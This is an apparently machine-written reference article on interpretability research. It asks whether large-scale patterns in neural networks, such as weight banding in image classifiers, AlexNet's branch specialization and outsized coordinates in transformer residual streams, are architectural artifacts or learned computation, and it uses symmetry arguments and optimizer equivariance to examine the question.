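# Architectural artifact or learned computation in large-scale neural network structure

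## Three large-scale patterns and the question of where they come from

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable values called weights, adds up the products and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations. Training starts with random weights and changes them a little at a time to reduce the network's errors on a large set of examples. The trained weights therefore contain some procedure for the task that nobody designed by hand, and interpretability researchers try to work out what it is.

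Most of their work concerns single neurons or small groups of neurons. Some regularities appear only at a larger scale, across a whole layer, branch or coordinate. *Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss et al., 2021) calls such a regularity a "structural phenomenon".

Large-scale structure in a neural network is hard to interpret because engineers also make choices at that scale. They choose how the layers connect, where the network discards information and which rule (the optimizer) updates the weights, and any of these choices might leave a visible pattern that has no function. An architectural artifact is a pattern that results from a design or training choice and plays no part in the network's computation. The word "artifact" alone also covers marks left by the optimizer. Learned computation is structure that training produced because it helps the network compute its output. Three patterns, two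 in image classifiers and one in language models, have become the standard cases for telling the two apart.

### Stripes in the last convolutional layer

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label. One of the best known is AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories from the ImageNet collection. Like most classifiers of its decade, it is convolutional. Each neuron in a convolutional layer receives input from only a small patch, and every neuron applies the same localized filter, according to Krizhevsky and colleagues' slides for the paper. The filter, or kernel, is a small grid of weights. Sliding it across the picture produces a grid of activations, called a channel, with high values wherever the picture matches the filter. AlexNet's first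 layer has 96 kernels and therefore 96 channels. A kernel in a later layer has a separate grid of weights for each input channel.

Pooling layers shrink the grids. AlexNet's pooling keeps the largest value in each window of 3 by 3 positions and moves the window two positions at a time, so a coarser grid remains. Many later classifiers end with something more drastic, global average pooling, which replaces the whole grid of a channel by its mean:

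$$y_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} x_c(i,j)$$

Here $x_c(i,j)$ is the activation of channel $c$ at row $i$ and column $j$ of a grid with $H$ rows and $W$ columns. Averaging reduces a 7 by 7 grid to one number per channel. Shuffling the 49 positions would not change this mean, so the rest of the network receives information about position only if the channels already encode it.

Petrov and colleagues studied how the weights of each kernel vary across space. A kernel with hundreds of input channels is too big to draw directly, so they used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates many channels with a few additive components. They reduced the channels to three components and drew these as red, green and blue. In the last convolutional layers of InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19, three widely used classifiers from 2014 and 2015, neuron after neuron showed the same horizontal stripes, a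 pattern called weight banding. Only the uniformity across neurons was unusual, not any single weight. Ludwig Schubert came across the pattern by accident and took it for a bug.

AlexNet has no such stripes. Petrov and colleagues attribute the difference to what follows the last convolution. They describe AlexNet as having no pooling there, although the AlexNet paper includes a max-pooling layer. That layer still outputs a grid of positions. Each neuron in the fully connected layer after it has a separate weight for every input, so this layer can treat the top of the image differently from the bottom. Its weights do vary strongly with vertical position.

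A kernel with horizontal stripes has similar weights from left to right but different weights from top to bottom, so its output depends on the vertical arrangement of its input. This led Petrov and colleagues to hypothesize that banding is a learned way of preserving spatial information that pooling would otherwise destroy. They tested the hypothesis by retraining networks on rotated images and with other kinds of pooling.

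### Edge filters on one processor, colour filters on the other

The second pattern began when Krizhevsky and colleagues split a network across two graphics processors because the 3 gigabytes of memory on each was too little to train it. Each processor held half of the kernels, and the two exchanged information only at certain layers. For example, kernels in the second layer took input only from channels on their own processor, while kernels in the third took input from all channels.

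The first layer acts directly on the red, green and blue values of the pixels, so its kernels can be plotted as small colour pictures. The 48 kernels on the first processor were "largely color-agnostic". They are mostly Gabor filters, black-and-white striped patches that respond to edges and textures of a particular orientation. The 48 on the other processor were "largely color-specific", and many of them are soft blobs of colour. Krizhevsky and colleagues did not assign these roles. They report that the same division appeared in every run, whatever the random starting weights, although the processors sometimes swapped roles.

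Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, treat this as the earliest known example of a general phenomenon. They define a branch as a sequence of layers that temporarily has no access to information computed in parallel elsewhere in the network. AlexNet's first two layers form two branches, and InceptionV1 contains nine blocks with four branches each. Branch specialization occurs when features of one kind gather in one branch, whereas in an ordinary layer a given feature is equally likely to appear at any neuron. The memory limit explains why AlexNet has separate branches, but not why its features divide by colour. Voss and colleagues propose that the separation revealed a grouping that also exists in unbranched networks, and they tested this by comparing networks with and without branches.

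### A few outsized coordinates in language models

The third pattern comes from transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector of numbers for each. This vector is the residual stream, and every block of the network reads from it and adds to it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the update as

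$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i)), \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates and $F_i$ is alternately an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token alone. The stream is a running sum, so whatever an early block adds stays there until a later block cancels it. Voss and colleagues point out that this also makes the blocks resemble parallel branches, since their contributions simply add up.

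RMSNorm is a normalization layer that rescales the vector to a fixed length before it enters a block, which keeps the numbers in a manageable range. The older variant, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor. When one coordinate is very large, normalization shrinks the others so much that the differences among them nearly vanish. For example, RMSNorm turns (100, 1, −1, 1) into roughly (2, 0.02, −0.02, 0.02), and it turns (100, −1, 1, 1) into almost the same vector.

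Attention blocks consist of several heads. For each token, a head computes a score $s_j$ against every token $j$ up to and including the current one, and softmax converts the scores into weights:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Because a head's attention weights are positive and add up to one, the head cannot give zero weight to every token, even when no token holds information the head can use. A large share of the weight often falls on one token, usually the first, whatever that token contains. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

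The optimizer matters for this case as well. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slope of the error with respect to each weight on a small batch of examples, then moves each weight against its slope by the same multiple of that slope. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet this way, with a momentum term that carries over part of the previous step. Adam, the usual choice for transformers, scales each weight's step separately by dividing a running average of its slope by the square root of a running average of its squared slope. If two weights have steady slopes of 10 and 0.1, SGD moves the first a hundred times as far as the second, while Adam moves both by about the same amount.

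Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, found the pattern while trying to save memory by storing activations and weights as 8-bit integers. Such a format has few steps and its scale must cover the largest value, so one extreme value can make small ones round to zero. The usual methods failed in large models because a few coordinates had values up to 20 times larger than those in the others. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 values of magnitude 6 or more, all in 6 coordinates. At that size, the extreme values appeared in every layer and at about three quarters of the token positions.

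Dettmers and colleagues measured the outliers at the inputs to attention and feed-forward layers. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) treat them as a property of the residual stream. They find this puzzling because nothing in the mathematics of the transformer gives a reason for one coordinate to differ from another, and they provisionally attribute the outliers to the Adam optimizer.

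### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

The literature uses "outlier" for at least two things that look alike on a plot. The coordinates that Dettmers and colleagues found are outlier dimensions, meaning fixed coordinates of the residual stream that are extreme for most inputs. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) ran 50,000 text fragments through a model and ranked the absolute values of all activations in a layer. They count a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its median activation falls within the top 1 percent of that ranking. In the last layers of eight models, which have between 3,584 and 5,120 coordinates, they found between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions.

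A massive activation is rarer and far more extreme. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude in its hidden state (the residual stream after a given layer, across all tokens). When LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, processes a short sentence, at most four of the roughly 40,000 values in a layer qualify. They occur only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest has a magnitude of about 2,000, while the median is 0.2. These values appear in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. Sun, Canziani and colleagues add that the values in the affected coordinates rise together and keep almost fixed ratios to one another.

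Outlier dimensions and massive activations both occur in fixed coordinates, which is presumably why people confuse them. In a table of a layer's activations, with a row per token and a column per coordinate, an outlier dimension is a column with large values in nearly every row, while a massive activation is a single cell. Sun, Chen and colleagues checked for overlap in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B using a version of Dettmers and colleagues' definition of outlier dimensions. They found 10 and 25 outlier dimensions, respectively, none of which was a coordinate with massive activations. Macocco and colleagues studied outlier dimensions in the last layers of eight other models and found no massive activations there. This is decent evidence that the two phenomena are separate in those models, but checking two models and one layer in each of eight others does not show that they never coincide.

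Other papers distinguish outlier dimensions from massive activations differently or not at all. Elhage and colleagues count any value above 6 as an outlier, which includes massive activations. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) groups extreme activations, weights and attention scores as "systematic outliers", and the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) equates one subtype, outliers in layer outputs, with massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) presents work on outlier dimensions as earlier research on massive activations. A finding about "outliers" may therefore concern a column, a cell or both, depending on the paper's definition.

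Which models count as having massive activations also depends on the threshold. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, applied the criterion of Sun, Chen and colleagues to 24 recent open models, including members of the Qwen, Gemma and gpt-oss families, and 20 met it. Qwen2.5-1.5B failed despite a peak activation of 7,968, because the median at that token is 13.9, which makes the ratio only about 574. Peaks across the survey ranged from the low hundreds to 696,320, the latter in the largest Gemma 3 model it covered. Massive activations are therefore common in current models, but their size depends heavily on the model family.

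### Origin, form, function and necessity

Vemula describes an "artifact-versus-function debate" over massive activations. Researchers on the artifact side point out that changes to the attention mechanism can shrink these activations with little or no loss of performance. Those on the functional side point to jobs that massive activations or attention sinks appear to do, such as regulating gradients during training or keeping the representations of different tokens from becoming too similar. Both sides could be right, because the first kind of evidence concerns what a differently built network could do without, while much of the second concerns what existing networks use.

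"Artifact or computation?" contains at least four questions:

- Origin: what conditions make the pattern appear?
- Form: why does it appear in this place, direction or axis and not another?
- Function: does the network's output depend on it?
- Necessity: could an equally good network do without it?

This sorting is the reference's own. The papers ask these questions in various combinations, often under a single word.

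Suppose a café table stands on an uneven floor with folded cardboard under one leg. The cardboard's origin is the uneven floor, since nobody would have put it there on a level one. Its form is partly an accident, because the waiter could have propped up either of two legs and happened to be standing next to this one. We can easily test its function by removing it and checking whether the table rocks. It is not necessary, since a table with three legs would stand firm on the same floor. A customer who knows only that the cardboard is there because of the uneven floor still doesn't know whether it is safe to remove.

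A design choice can create a need that training then meets. If Petrov and colleagues are right about banding, global average pooling discards information about position that helps to classify photographs, and the stripes preserve some of it. The architecture would then be a cause of the pattern, but the pattern would not be an architectural artifact as defined above, because it serves a function. Petrov and colleagues leave open whether banding is "good" or "bad". They think it encodes useful information, but they suspect that channels could concentrate on relations between features if position had a more efficient route through the network.

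Elhage and colleagues explicitly separate the question of function from the question of form. They ask what purpose the outsized coordinates serve and why large features line up with single coordinates, but their experiments address only the second question. Even if Adam is the whole reason a large feature occupies one coordinate instead of spreading over hundreds, the model's predictions could still depend on that feature.

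In their abstract and introduction, Sun, Canziani and colleagues make three claims about massive activations and attention sinks. They call the fact that the two occur together "largely an architectural artifact", assign each a function, and report that they could suppress either one without making the model worse at language modelling. These claims are reasonably consistent because they address different questions, about origin, function and necessity. The word "artifact" applies to the two phenomena occurring together, not to either of them.

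For someone interpreting a network, mistakes in the two directions have different consequences. Misreading an artifact as a mechanism adds a step to the account of the algorithm that the network does not perform. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports measurements that could easily be misread this way. In models with very large activations in their middle layers, one or two directions explain 50 to 90 percent of the variance in those layers, while models without such activations need hundreds. This is probably because a few enormous values dominate any measure based on variance, whatever the other coordinates contain, and not because the first group of models compresses its knowledge of language into a couple of directions.

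Macocco and colleagues found that in five of their eight models, a few outlier dimensions push the output towards very common words such as "the" and "in", a sensible default because these words make up so much of any text. An analyst might reasonably discard the outliers as numerical artifacts, but would then be unable to explain where the default comes from in those models.

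## What symmetry predicts before training

Symmetry provides some evidence about a pattern before anyone trains a network. Suppose that a transformation, such as swapping two neurons, changes neither what the network computes nor how its training proceeds. Then a pattern and its transformed version should appear equally often over many training runs. If one version consistently appears more often, something in the architecture, the training procedure or the data must distinguish them.

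Symmetry is easy to apply to weight banding. If a classifier has square kernels and square pooling windows, swapping the rows and columns of every kernel and every image leaves its outputs unchanged. The random starting weights and the optimizer don't distinguish rows from columns either. The architecture therefore cannot explain why the stripes run horizontally rather than vertically. That preference has to come from the photographs, which have a top and a bottom, or from the way engineers prepare them. This symmetry has no bearing on why there are stripes at all.

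### Interchangeable channels

In an ordinary layer the relevant transformation is a permutation, meaning a reordering of the neurons. Write two successive layers as

$$h = \sigma(Wx + b), \qquad y = Vh$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately. Row $i$ of $W$ holds the incoming weights of neuron $i$, and column $i$ of $V$ holds its outgoing weights. Swap rows $i$ and $j$ of $W$, the matching entries of $b$, and columns $i$ and $j$ of $V$. The two neurons have traded places, and $y$ is the same as before because the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter. The channels of a convolutional layer can trade places in the same way.

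Researchers usually draw all the starting weights of a layer independently from one distribution, so the swapped start is as likely as the original. SGD and Adam each apply one formula to every weight, so a swapped start leads to a swapped result. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) uses this reasoning in a proof about networks that learn modular addition and extends it from gradient descent to Adam.

It follows that, given the set of features a layer has learned, every arrangement of them over its neurons is equally likely. Researchers measure branch specialization against the random placement this implies.

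AlexNet's first layer has only part of this symmetry. Two channels can trade places only if they are on the same processor, because each processor's channels feed different second-layer kernels. Exchanging the entire contents of the two processors is also a symmetry. Colour filters should therefore be equally likely to end up on either processor, which fits the report by Krizhevsky and colleagues that the processors sometimes swapped roles. The symmetry doesn't determine whether the colour filters gather on one processor in the first place.

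### Rotations of the residual stream

The residual stream of a transformer has a much larger symmetry. Consider a feed-forward block that adds $W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}N(h))$ to the stream $h$, where $N$ is the normalization. The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ reads from the stream and $W_{\text{out}}$ writes to it. Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, which is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. It preserves lengths and angles, and its inverse is its transpose $Q^\top$.

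Now replace every writing matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ by $QW_{\text{out}}$ and every reading matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ by $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$. The embedding matrix, which turns tokens into the first vectors of the stream, counts as a writer. The output matrix, which turns the last vectors into predictions, counts as a reader. If the stream that enters the altered block is $Qh$ instead of $h$, the stream that leaves it is

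$$Qh + QW_{\text{out}}\,\sigma\big(W_{\text{in}}Q^\top N(Qh)\big) = Q\big[h + W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}N(h))\big]$$

This step requires $N(Qh) = QN(h)$, which holds for RMSNorm because it divides a vector by its length (times a constant), and a rotation doesn't change the length. The inner $Q^\top$ then cancels the rotation before the nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts, so $\sigma$ gets the same input as before and can work coordinate by coordinate, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. In an attention block, the same cancellation leaves the queries, keys and values unchanged, and therefore the attention scores too. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) gives the proof for a complete transformer block.

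The altered network's stream is a rotated copy of the original at every layer, and the output matrix undoes the rotation at the end. Every prediction stays the same, although almost every coordinate of the stream changes. *ARO* (2026) stresses that the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix must share one rotation. Otherwise the stream would be a meaningless sum of vectors from different coordinate systems.

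A privileged basis is a set of coordinate axes whose directions behave differently from random directions. Elhage and colleagues inferred from a symmetry argument that the residual stream should have none. They expected a large feature to have roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its magnitude in each of the $d$ coordinates. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, a feature of magnitude 20 would add about 0.56 to a typical coordinate.

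This prediction is easier to refute than the one about permutations. Every feature in an ordinary layer has to sit at some neuron, so we learn little from its position in a single network. But a random direction in 1,280 dimensions almost never lies close to an axis. Its component along any given axis has a standard deviation of 0.028 times its length, so a component of 0.9 times its length would be 32 standard deviations from zero. A large feature on one coordinate in a single trained network is therefore good evidence that something broke the symmetry.

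The exact symmetry requires a normalization that doesn't depend on the axes. LayerNorm's per-coordinate factors break the symmetry, because stretching the axes by different amounts and then rotating does not give the same result as rotating first. Subtracting the mean also breaks it, because this removes the component along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), which most rotations change. Many versions of RMSNorm also have per-coordinate factors, so the derivation requires a version with at most one learned factor for the whole vector.

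In a finished model there is a way around this restriction. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models with 4-bit numbers, first absorbs the learned factors into the adjacent weight matrices and then rotates. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) rewrites LayerNorm as an RMSNorm that comes after the matrix

$$M = I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

which subtracts the mean, and before the learned factors. Neighbouring layers can absorb both. During training, however, the factors are separate parameters with separate gradients, one for each axis. The rewritten model computes the same function as the original, but it didn't train in that form, so the rewriting doesn't show that training was free of any preference for the axes.

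### SGD preserves rotations and Adam does not

So far the derivation covers only what a network computes. A prediction about trained networks also needs starting weights and an update rule with the same symmetry. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, explain the argument with two people who solve the same regression problem by gradient descent. The second works in rotated coordinates and starts from correspondingly rotated weights. If the second person's weights are the rotated version of the first person's at one step, they still are at the next, so by induction they are at the end of training. When the distribution of starting weights is also unchanged by rotation, every outcome is exactly as likely as each of its rotated versions.

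Li and colleagues list the conditions that the training procedure must meet for each symmetry. Their list covers fully connected networks and transformations of the input data, but the same induction works for the residual stream.

| Transformation | Optimizers | Starting weights | Penalty on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping signs of coordinates | AdaGrad, Adam | Symmetric around zero | Any $\ell_p$ norm |
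| Reordering coordinates | AdaGrad, Adam | Independent, same distribution | Any $\ell_p$ norm |
| Rotation | SGD, also with momentum | Independent, same Gaussian | $\ell_2$ norm |

AdaGrad, a predecessor of Adam, also scales each weight's step separately. SGD also meets the conditions in the top two rows, because sign flips and reorderings are special cases of orthogonal transformations.

An optimizer is equivariant under rotation if rotating the parameters before training only rotates the result and leaves the learned function unchanged. Li and colleagues use a small example to show how this limits learning. Each input is a $d$-dimensional vector with a single nonzero entry, either 1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that entry. The task is easy if you look at the coordinates. But a rotation-equivariant method's predictions can depend on a new input only through its inner products with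 the training examples. If no training example has its nonzero entry in the same coordinate, all those products are zero whichever sign the new entry has, so the method can only guess. With $d/2$ training examples, this happens for at least half of the coordinates.

The equivariance of SGD follows from one line of calculus. Let $\theta$ be all the weights together and $L$ the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. If a rotation $Q$ of the weights never changes the loss, then $L(Q\theta) = L(\theta)$ for every $\theta$, and differentiating both sides gives

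$$\nabla L(Q\theta) = Q\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

The gradient rotates along with the weights, so a step of size $\eta$ from the rotated start ends at $Q\theta - \eta Q\nabla L(\theta) = Q(\theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta))$, the rotated version of where the original step ends. Momentum adds fixed multiples of earlier gradients, which also rotate. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) gives the corresponding statement for rotated training data and any number of steps. Rotating the data therefore can never make gradient descent learn a curved decision boundary where it would otherwise have learned a straight one.

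The argument fails for Adam because squaring each slope separately doesn't commute with a rotation. This is visible in the first step, when Adam's running averages, after the usual correction for starting at zero, are just the slope and its square. Each weight's step is then its slope divided by the slope's absolute value, which is the slope's sign.

Suppose two weights have gradient (3, 1). Ignoring the step size and the minus sign throughout, Adam moves along (1, 1). Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees changes the gradient to (1.41, 2.83). Adam again moves along (1, 1) in the rotated coordinates, but this is (1.41, 0) in the original ones. Adam's step therefore depends on the coordinate system, even though the point and the slope are the same. SGD moves along (1.41, 2.83) in the rotated coordinates, which is (3, 1) in the original ones, the same step it takes without the rotation.

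A rotation by 90 degrees makes no difference to Adam. The gradient becomes (−1, 3), the step becomes (−1, 1), and rotating the step back gives (1, 1) as before. Such a rotation is a signed permutation, meaning that it only reorders the axes and flips signs. Adam is equivariant under all signed permutations.

Adam may well favour putting a large feature of a language model on a single axis, but it doesn't favour any particular axis. The massive activations of LLaMA2-7B should therefore sit in coordinates 1415 and 2533 only because of its random starting weights, and a second training run from different starting weights should put them elsewhere.

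### Nine optimizers and pairs of twins

In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) turns this reasoning into a general test for optimizers and measures how far apart equivalent networks end up. The model stores a matrix as a product, $W = UV^\top$. Replacing $U$ and $V$ with $UQ$ and $VQ$, for any orthogonal $Q$, leaves the product unchanged, so the loss cannot depend on $Q$.

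His smallest example shows that Adam's dependence on the axes affects the learned function as well as the coordinates. $U$ and $V$ both start at (1, 0), so their product is 1, and the loss is half the squared product. With a step size of 0.1, one Adam step reduces the product to 0.81. If both factors are first rotated by 45 degrees to (0.71, 0.71), their product is still 1, but one Adam step reduces it to 0.74. Gradient descent gives 0.81 from either start.

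The criterion applies to update rules that use only the current gradient $G$, written as a matrix. Such a rule is equivariant exactly when it has the form

$$\Phi(G) = H(GG^\top)\,G$$

for some matrix-valued function $H$. The entries of $GG^\top$ are the inner products between the rows of the gradient, and a rotation leaves these unchanged. The rule may therefore rescale and mix the rows according to their lengths and the angles between them, but it may not use the individual coordinates. Singh also proves that applying a fixed nonlinear function $\phi$ to each entry always breaks the symmetry. Rotating a row $(x, 0)$ by an angle $\alpha$ turns its first entry into $x\cos\alpha$, so equivariance would require $\phi(x\cos\alpha) = \phi(x)\cos\alpha$ for every angle, and only a linear function satisfies that. Adam's first step takes the sign of each entry, which is about as far from linear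 as a function can be.

Singh used this reasoning, along with separate proofs for rules with memory, to classify nine optimizers by whether they are equivariant. Four are: gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo and "scalar-Adam", a variant of Adam in which all weights share one scale. Muon and Shampoo transform each gradient matrix as a whole. Adam, RMSProp, signum, Lion and Adafactor are not equivariant. He then tested all nine on recovering a 40 by 40 matrix of rank 3 from 462 measurements, which infinitely many matrices fit perfectly. The average error, relative to the size of the true matrix, was 0.000 for Muon, 0.131 for gradient descent, 0.201 for scalar-Adam and 0.286 for Shampoo. The five non-equivariant optimizers had errors between 0.425 (Lion) and 0.573 (Adam).

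The split is clean, but accuracy on this task is only an indirect sign of equivariance. On larger matrices, Shampoo did worse than Adam at four of five sizes, and signum recovered the matrix almost exactly when Singh trained it for longer. He also built an equivariant rule that did worse than Adam. Changing Adam just enough to restore the symmetry, while keeping different scales for different rows, closed only about 30 percent of the gap to scalar-Adam.

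A more direct experiment kept the data and starting weights fixed and changed only the axes, on twelve versions of the recovery task. The two changes of axes, a signed permutation and a general rotation, moved the starting weights by about the same distance. But the signed permutation changed the matrix Adam learned by less than one part in a trillion, while the rotation changed it by 33 percent. Neither affected the results of gradient descent or scalar-Adam beyond rounding error. Adam's average error was about the same with and without the rotation, so the axes affected which solution it found but not how good that solution was.

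Singh ran the corresponding test on a small transformer with two layers of four attention heads each, which learned addition modulo 47. A head's attention scores depend on its query and key matrices only through the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, so rotating both matrices together doesn't change the scores. He trained pairs of "twins" that differed only by such a rotation in each head, using the same data in the same order. As a control, he trained other pairs without a rotation, after making random changes of about one ten-millionth to one twin's weights.

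After a single Adam step, the rotated twins' outputs differed by 0.4 percent, about ten thousand times the difference between the control pair's outputs. By the end of training, the twins' query-key products differed by an average of 56 percent across all heads, although the twins were almost equally accurate. Under SGD and scalar-Adam, the rotated twins continued to match up to rounding error. Under Muon they diverged, but the control pair diverged by the same amount, which suggests that the cause was numerical instability rather than the rotation.

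This is strong evidence that Adam breaks a rotation symmetry inside real transformers, including a six-layer one that Singh trained on text. But the rotation acts within attention heads, not on the residual stream, and Singh didn't measure whether anything lined up with the axes. The twins show that the coordinate system affects the outcome under Adam, but not that it produces outsized coordinates.

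### Kurtosis as a test for a privileged basis

To detect alignment with the axes in a trained model, Elhage and colleagues wanted a measure that needs no arbitrary threshold for what counts as an outlier. They chose kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For the $d$ coordinates $x_i$ of one token's vector, with mean $\bar{x}$, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2\right)^2}$$

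Fourth powers give extreme values a great deal of weight, and the denominator removes the effect of overall scale.

Without a privileged basis, each feature should point in a random direction. A standard way to generate a random direction is to draw every coordinate independently from the same Gaussian distribution and then rescale the vector, because the resulting distribution is the same in every direction. Each feature therefore contributes approximately Gaussian values to the coordinates. The full vector is the sum of these contributions, and a sum of independent Gaussian values is also Gaussian. A Gaussian with variance $s^2$ has an average fourth power of $3s^4$, so the kurtosis should be 3.

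Suppose one of 1,280 coordinates equals 20 and the rest are standard Gaussian. The average square is (1,279 + 400)/1,280, or about 1.31. The average fourth power is (1,279 × 3 + 160,000)/1,280, or about 128. The mean is close enough to zero to ignore, so the kurtosis is roughly 128/1.31², or about 74. Almost all of it comes from the one large coordinate. A random rotation preserves the vector's length but spreads the 20 over all the coordinates, which brings the kurtosis close to 3.

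The kurtosis of a single Gaussian vector varies slightly from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of about 0.14 at this width, so Elhage and colleagues average it over many tokens. But the average doesn't distinguish outlier dimensions from massive activations. If one token in a hundred has a coordinate of 2,000 and all the other values are standard Gaussian, the kurtosis is about 1,279 at that token and 3 elsewhere, and the average is 16. A moderately large coordinate at every token could produce the same average.

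An average kurtosis well above 3 is good evidence of a privileged basis, but a value of 3 doesn't rule one out. Elhage and colleagues mention that the strengths of the features could themselves be Gaussian. The kurtosis would then be 3 even if each coordinate carried exactly one feature, the closest possible alignment with the axes. They think this unlikely because they expect many features to be sparse, meaning zero for most inputs, and sparse features have heavy tails.

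The test can miss alignment in other ways. A coordinate that equals 1 at every token while the others vary is plainly different from a random direction, but the test can miss it because 1 is an unremarkable value within any single vector. Coordinates with light tails can also offset those with heavy ones. A vector whose coordinates are 1 and −1 in equal numbers has a kurtosis of 1, so mixing such values with a few large ones can bring the kurtosis back to 3.

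### What a broken symmetry leaves open

When the kurtosis of a real model is far above 3, the symmetry argument implies that something must distinguish the axes. The possible causes are violations of the argument's conditions, including LayerNorm's learned factors and mean subtraction, Adam, and starting weights drawn from a non-Gaussian distribution. For example, the distribution of independent uniform weights is unchanged by permutations but not by rotations. Rounding in computer arithmetic also depends on the coordinates.

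Singh notes that weight decay, which shrinks all weights by the same fraction at each step, commutes with rotations and so cannot cause features to align with the axes. The same reasoning rules out momentum. Several possible causes remain in a typical language model, and the symmetry argument gives no way to rank them. Some may have no effect, because a training rule can depend on the axes without pulling features towards them. To identify the cause, researchers need new training runs that remove one candidate at a time, for example by modifying the normalization or replacing Adam with SGD.

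With a suitable normalization, or after absorbing the normalization's axis-dependent parts into the weights, we can rotate a trained model so that a large feature no longer lies on any one coordinate, without changing the predictions beyond rounding error. The predictions therefore don't depend on the feature's alignment with a coordinate. They may still depend on the feature itself, and removing it from the rotated model would do exactly as much damage as removing it from the original.

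## Comparing networks with and without branches

If the neurons of an ordinary layer are interchangeable, the layer's learned features should be distributed among them at random. AlexNet's were not, which Krizhevsky and colleagues attributed to the restricted connections between its two processors. Voss and colleagues argue that branches only make an existing division visible.

An uneven distribution of features in a branched network supports the first of these two claims. The second requires finding the division in a network, or part of a network, that has no branches.

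### AlexNet and its retrained copies

Krizhevsky and colleagues don't say how many runs produced the colour division or how many colour kernels each processor had.

A rough calculation shows how unevenly chance could divide the kernels. Suppose half of the 96 first-layer kernels respond to colour. Random placement would put 24 of them on each processor on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.5. Even a split of 32 to 16 would be more than three standard deviations from the average, and the description of one processor's kernels as "largely color-specific" suggests a far more uneven split.

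Voss and colleagues report that the division consistently reappears when they retrain AlexNet. They also found it in other architectures whose first few layers they split into two branches, including networks trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet. They give no counts for these runs either. The division is therefore unlikely to result from a particular random initialization or a quirk of ImageNet. But all of these networks had branches and learned from natural photographs, so the repetitions don't show whether the division would exist without branches.

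AlexNet's fourth and fifth layers were also split between the processors, but specialization there is much less clear. Voss and colleagues saw dozens of small clusters of neurons, each on one side or the other, rather than one overall split, and they admit that they might be seeing patterns in noise. They found clear specialization in later layers mainly where a branch makes up a small fraction of its layer. Their best examples come from InceptionV1.

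### Counting features in InceptionV1

In InceptionV1's blocks, the branch with the largest kernels (5×5 positions) is the smallest. In the block mixed3a, this branch has 32 of the 256 neurons. Voss and colleagues sorted the block's neurons into categories and found 9 that distinguish black-and-white from colour, all in the 5×5 branch.

Under random placement, the first detector lands in the branch with probability 32/256. If it does, 31 of the remaining 255 places are in the branch, and so on:

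$$P = \frac{32}{256}\cdot\frac{31}{255}\cdots\frac{24}{248} \approx 2.5\times 10^{-9}$$

This probability is about 2.5 in a billion, consistent with Voss and colleagues' figure of less than 1 in $10^8$. In the next block, mixed3b, all 30 curve-related features are in the 5×5 branch, which has 96 of the 480 neurons. The same calculation gives about $1.7\times10^{-23}$, and their figure is less than 1 in $10^{20}$.

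Such numbers are valid only if someone chose the category and the branch before looking at the data, and Voss and colleagues probably noticed the pattern first. But even if they had checked 100 categories in each of InceptionV1's 36 branches, they would have made 3,600 comparisons, and the probability that at least one would give a result as unlikely as 2.5 in a billion is at most 9 in a million. So selecting the most striking case can't explain the result.

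The labels are a more difficult problem because people assigned them by hand, and the article doesn't say whether they knew which branch each neuron belonged to. Someone who has noticed that a branch contains many colour detectors may be more likely to label a borderline neuron in that branch as one. But moderate bias of this kind would not explain the result. If three more detectors outside the branch had been given a different label, the true count would be 9 of 12, and the probability of at least 9 would still be only about 4 in 10 million. Bias could explain the result only if the categories themselves followed the branches, and labelling neurons without knowing their branch would rule this out.

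The 30 curve-related features include simple curves, double curves, circles, spirals and S-shapes, which presumably share many of their inputs. In a layer without branches, the permutation symmetry holds however closely the features resemble one another, so the calculation is a valid test of whether the branches affect where features go.

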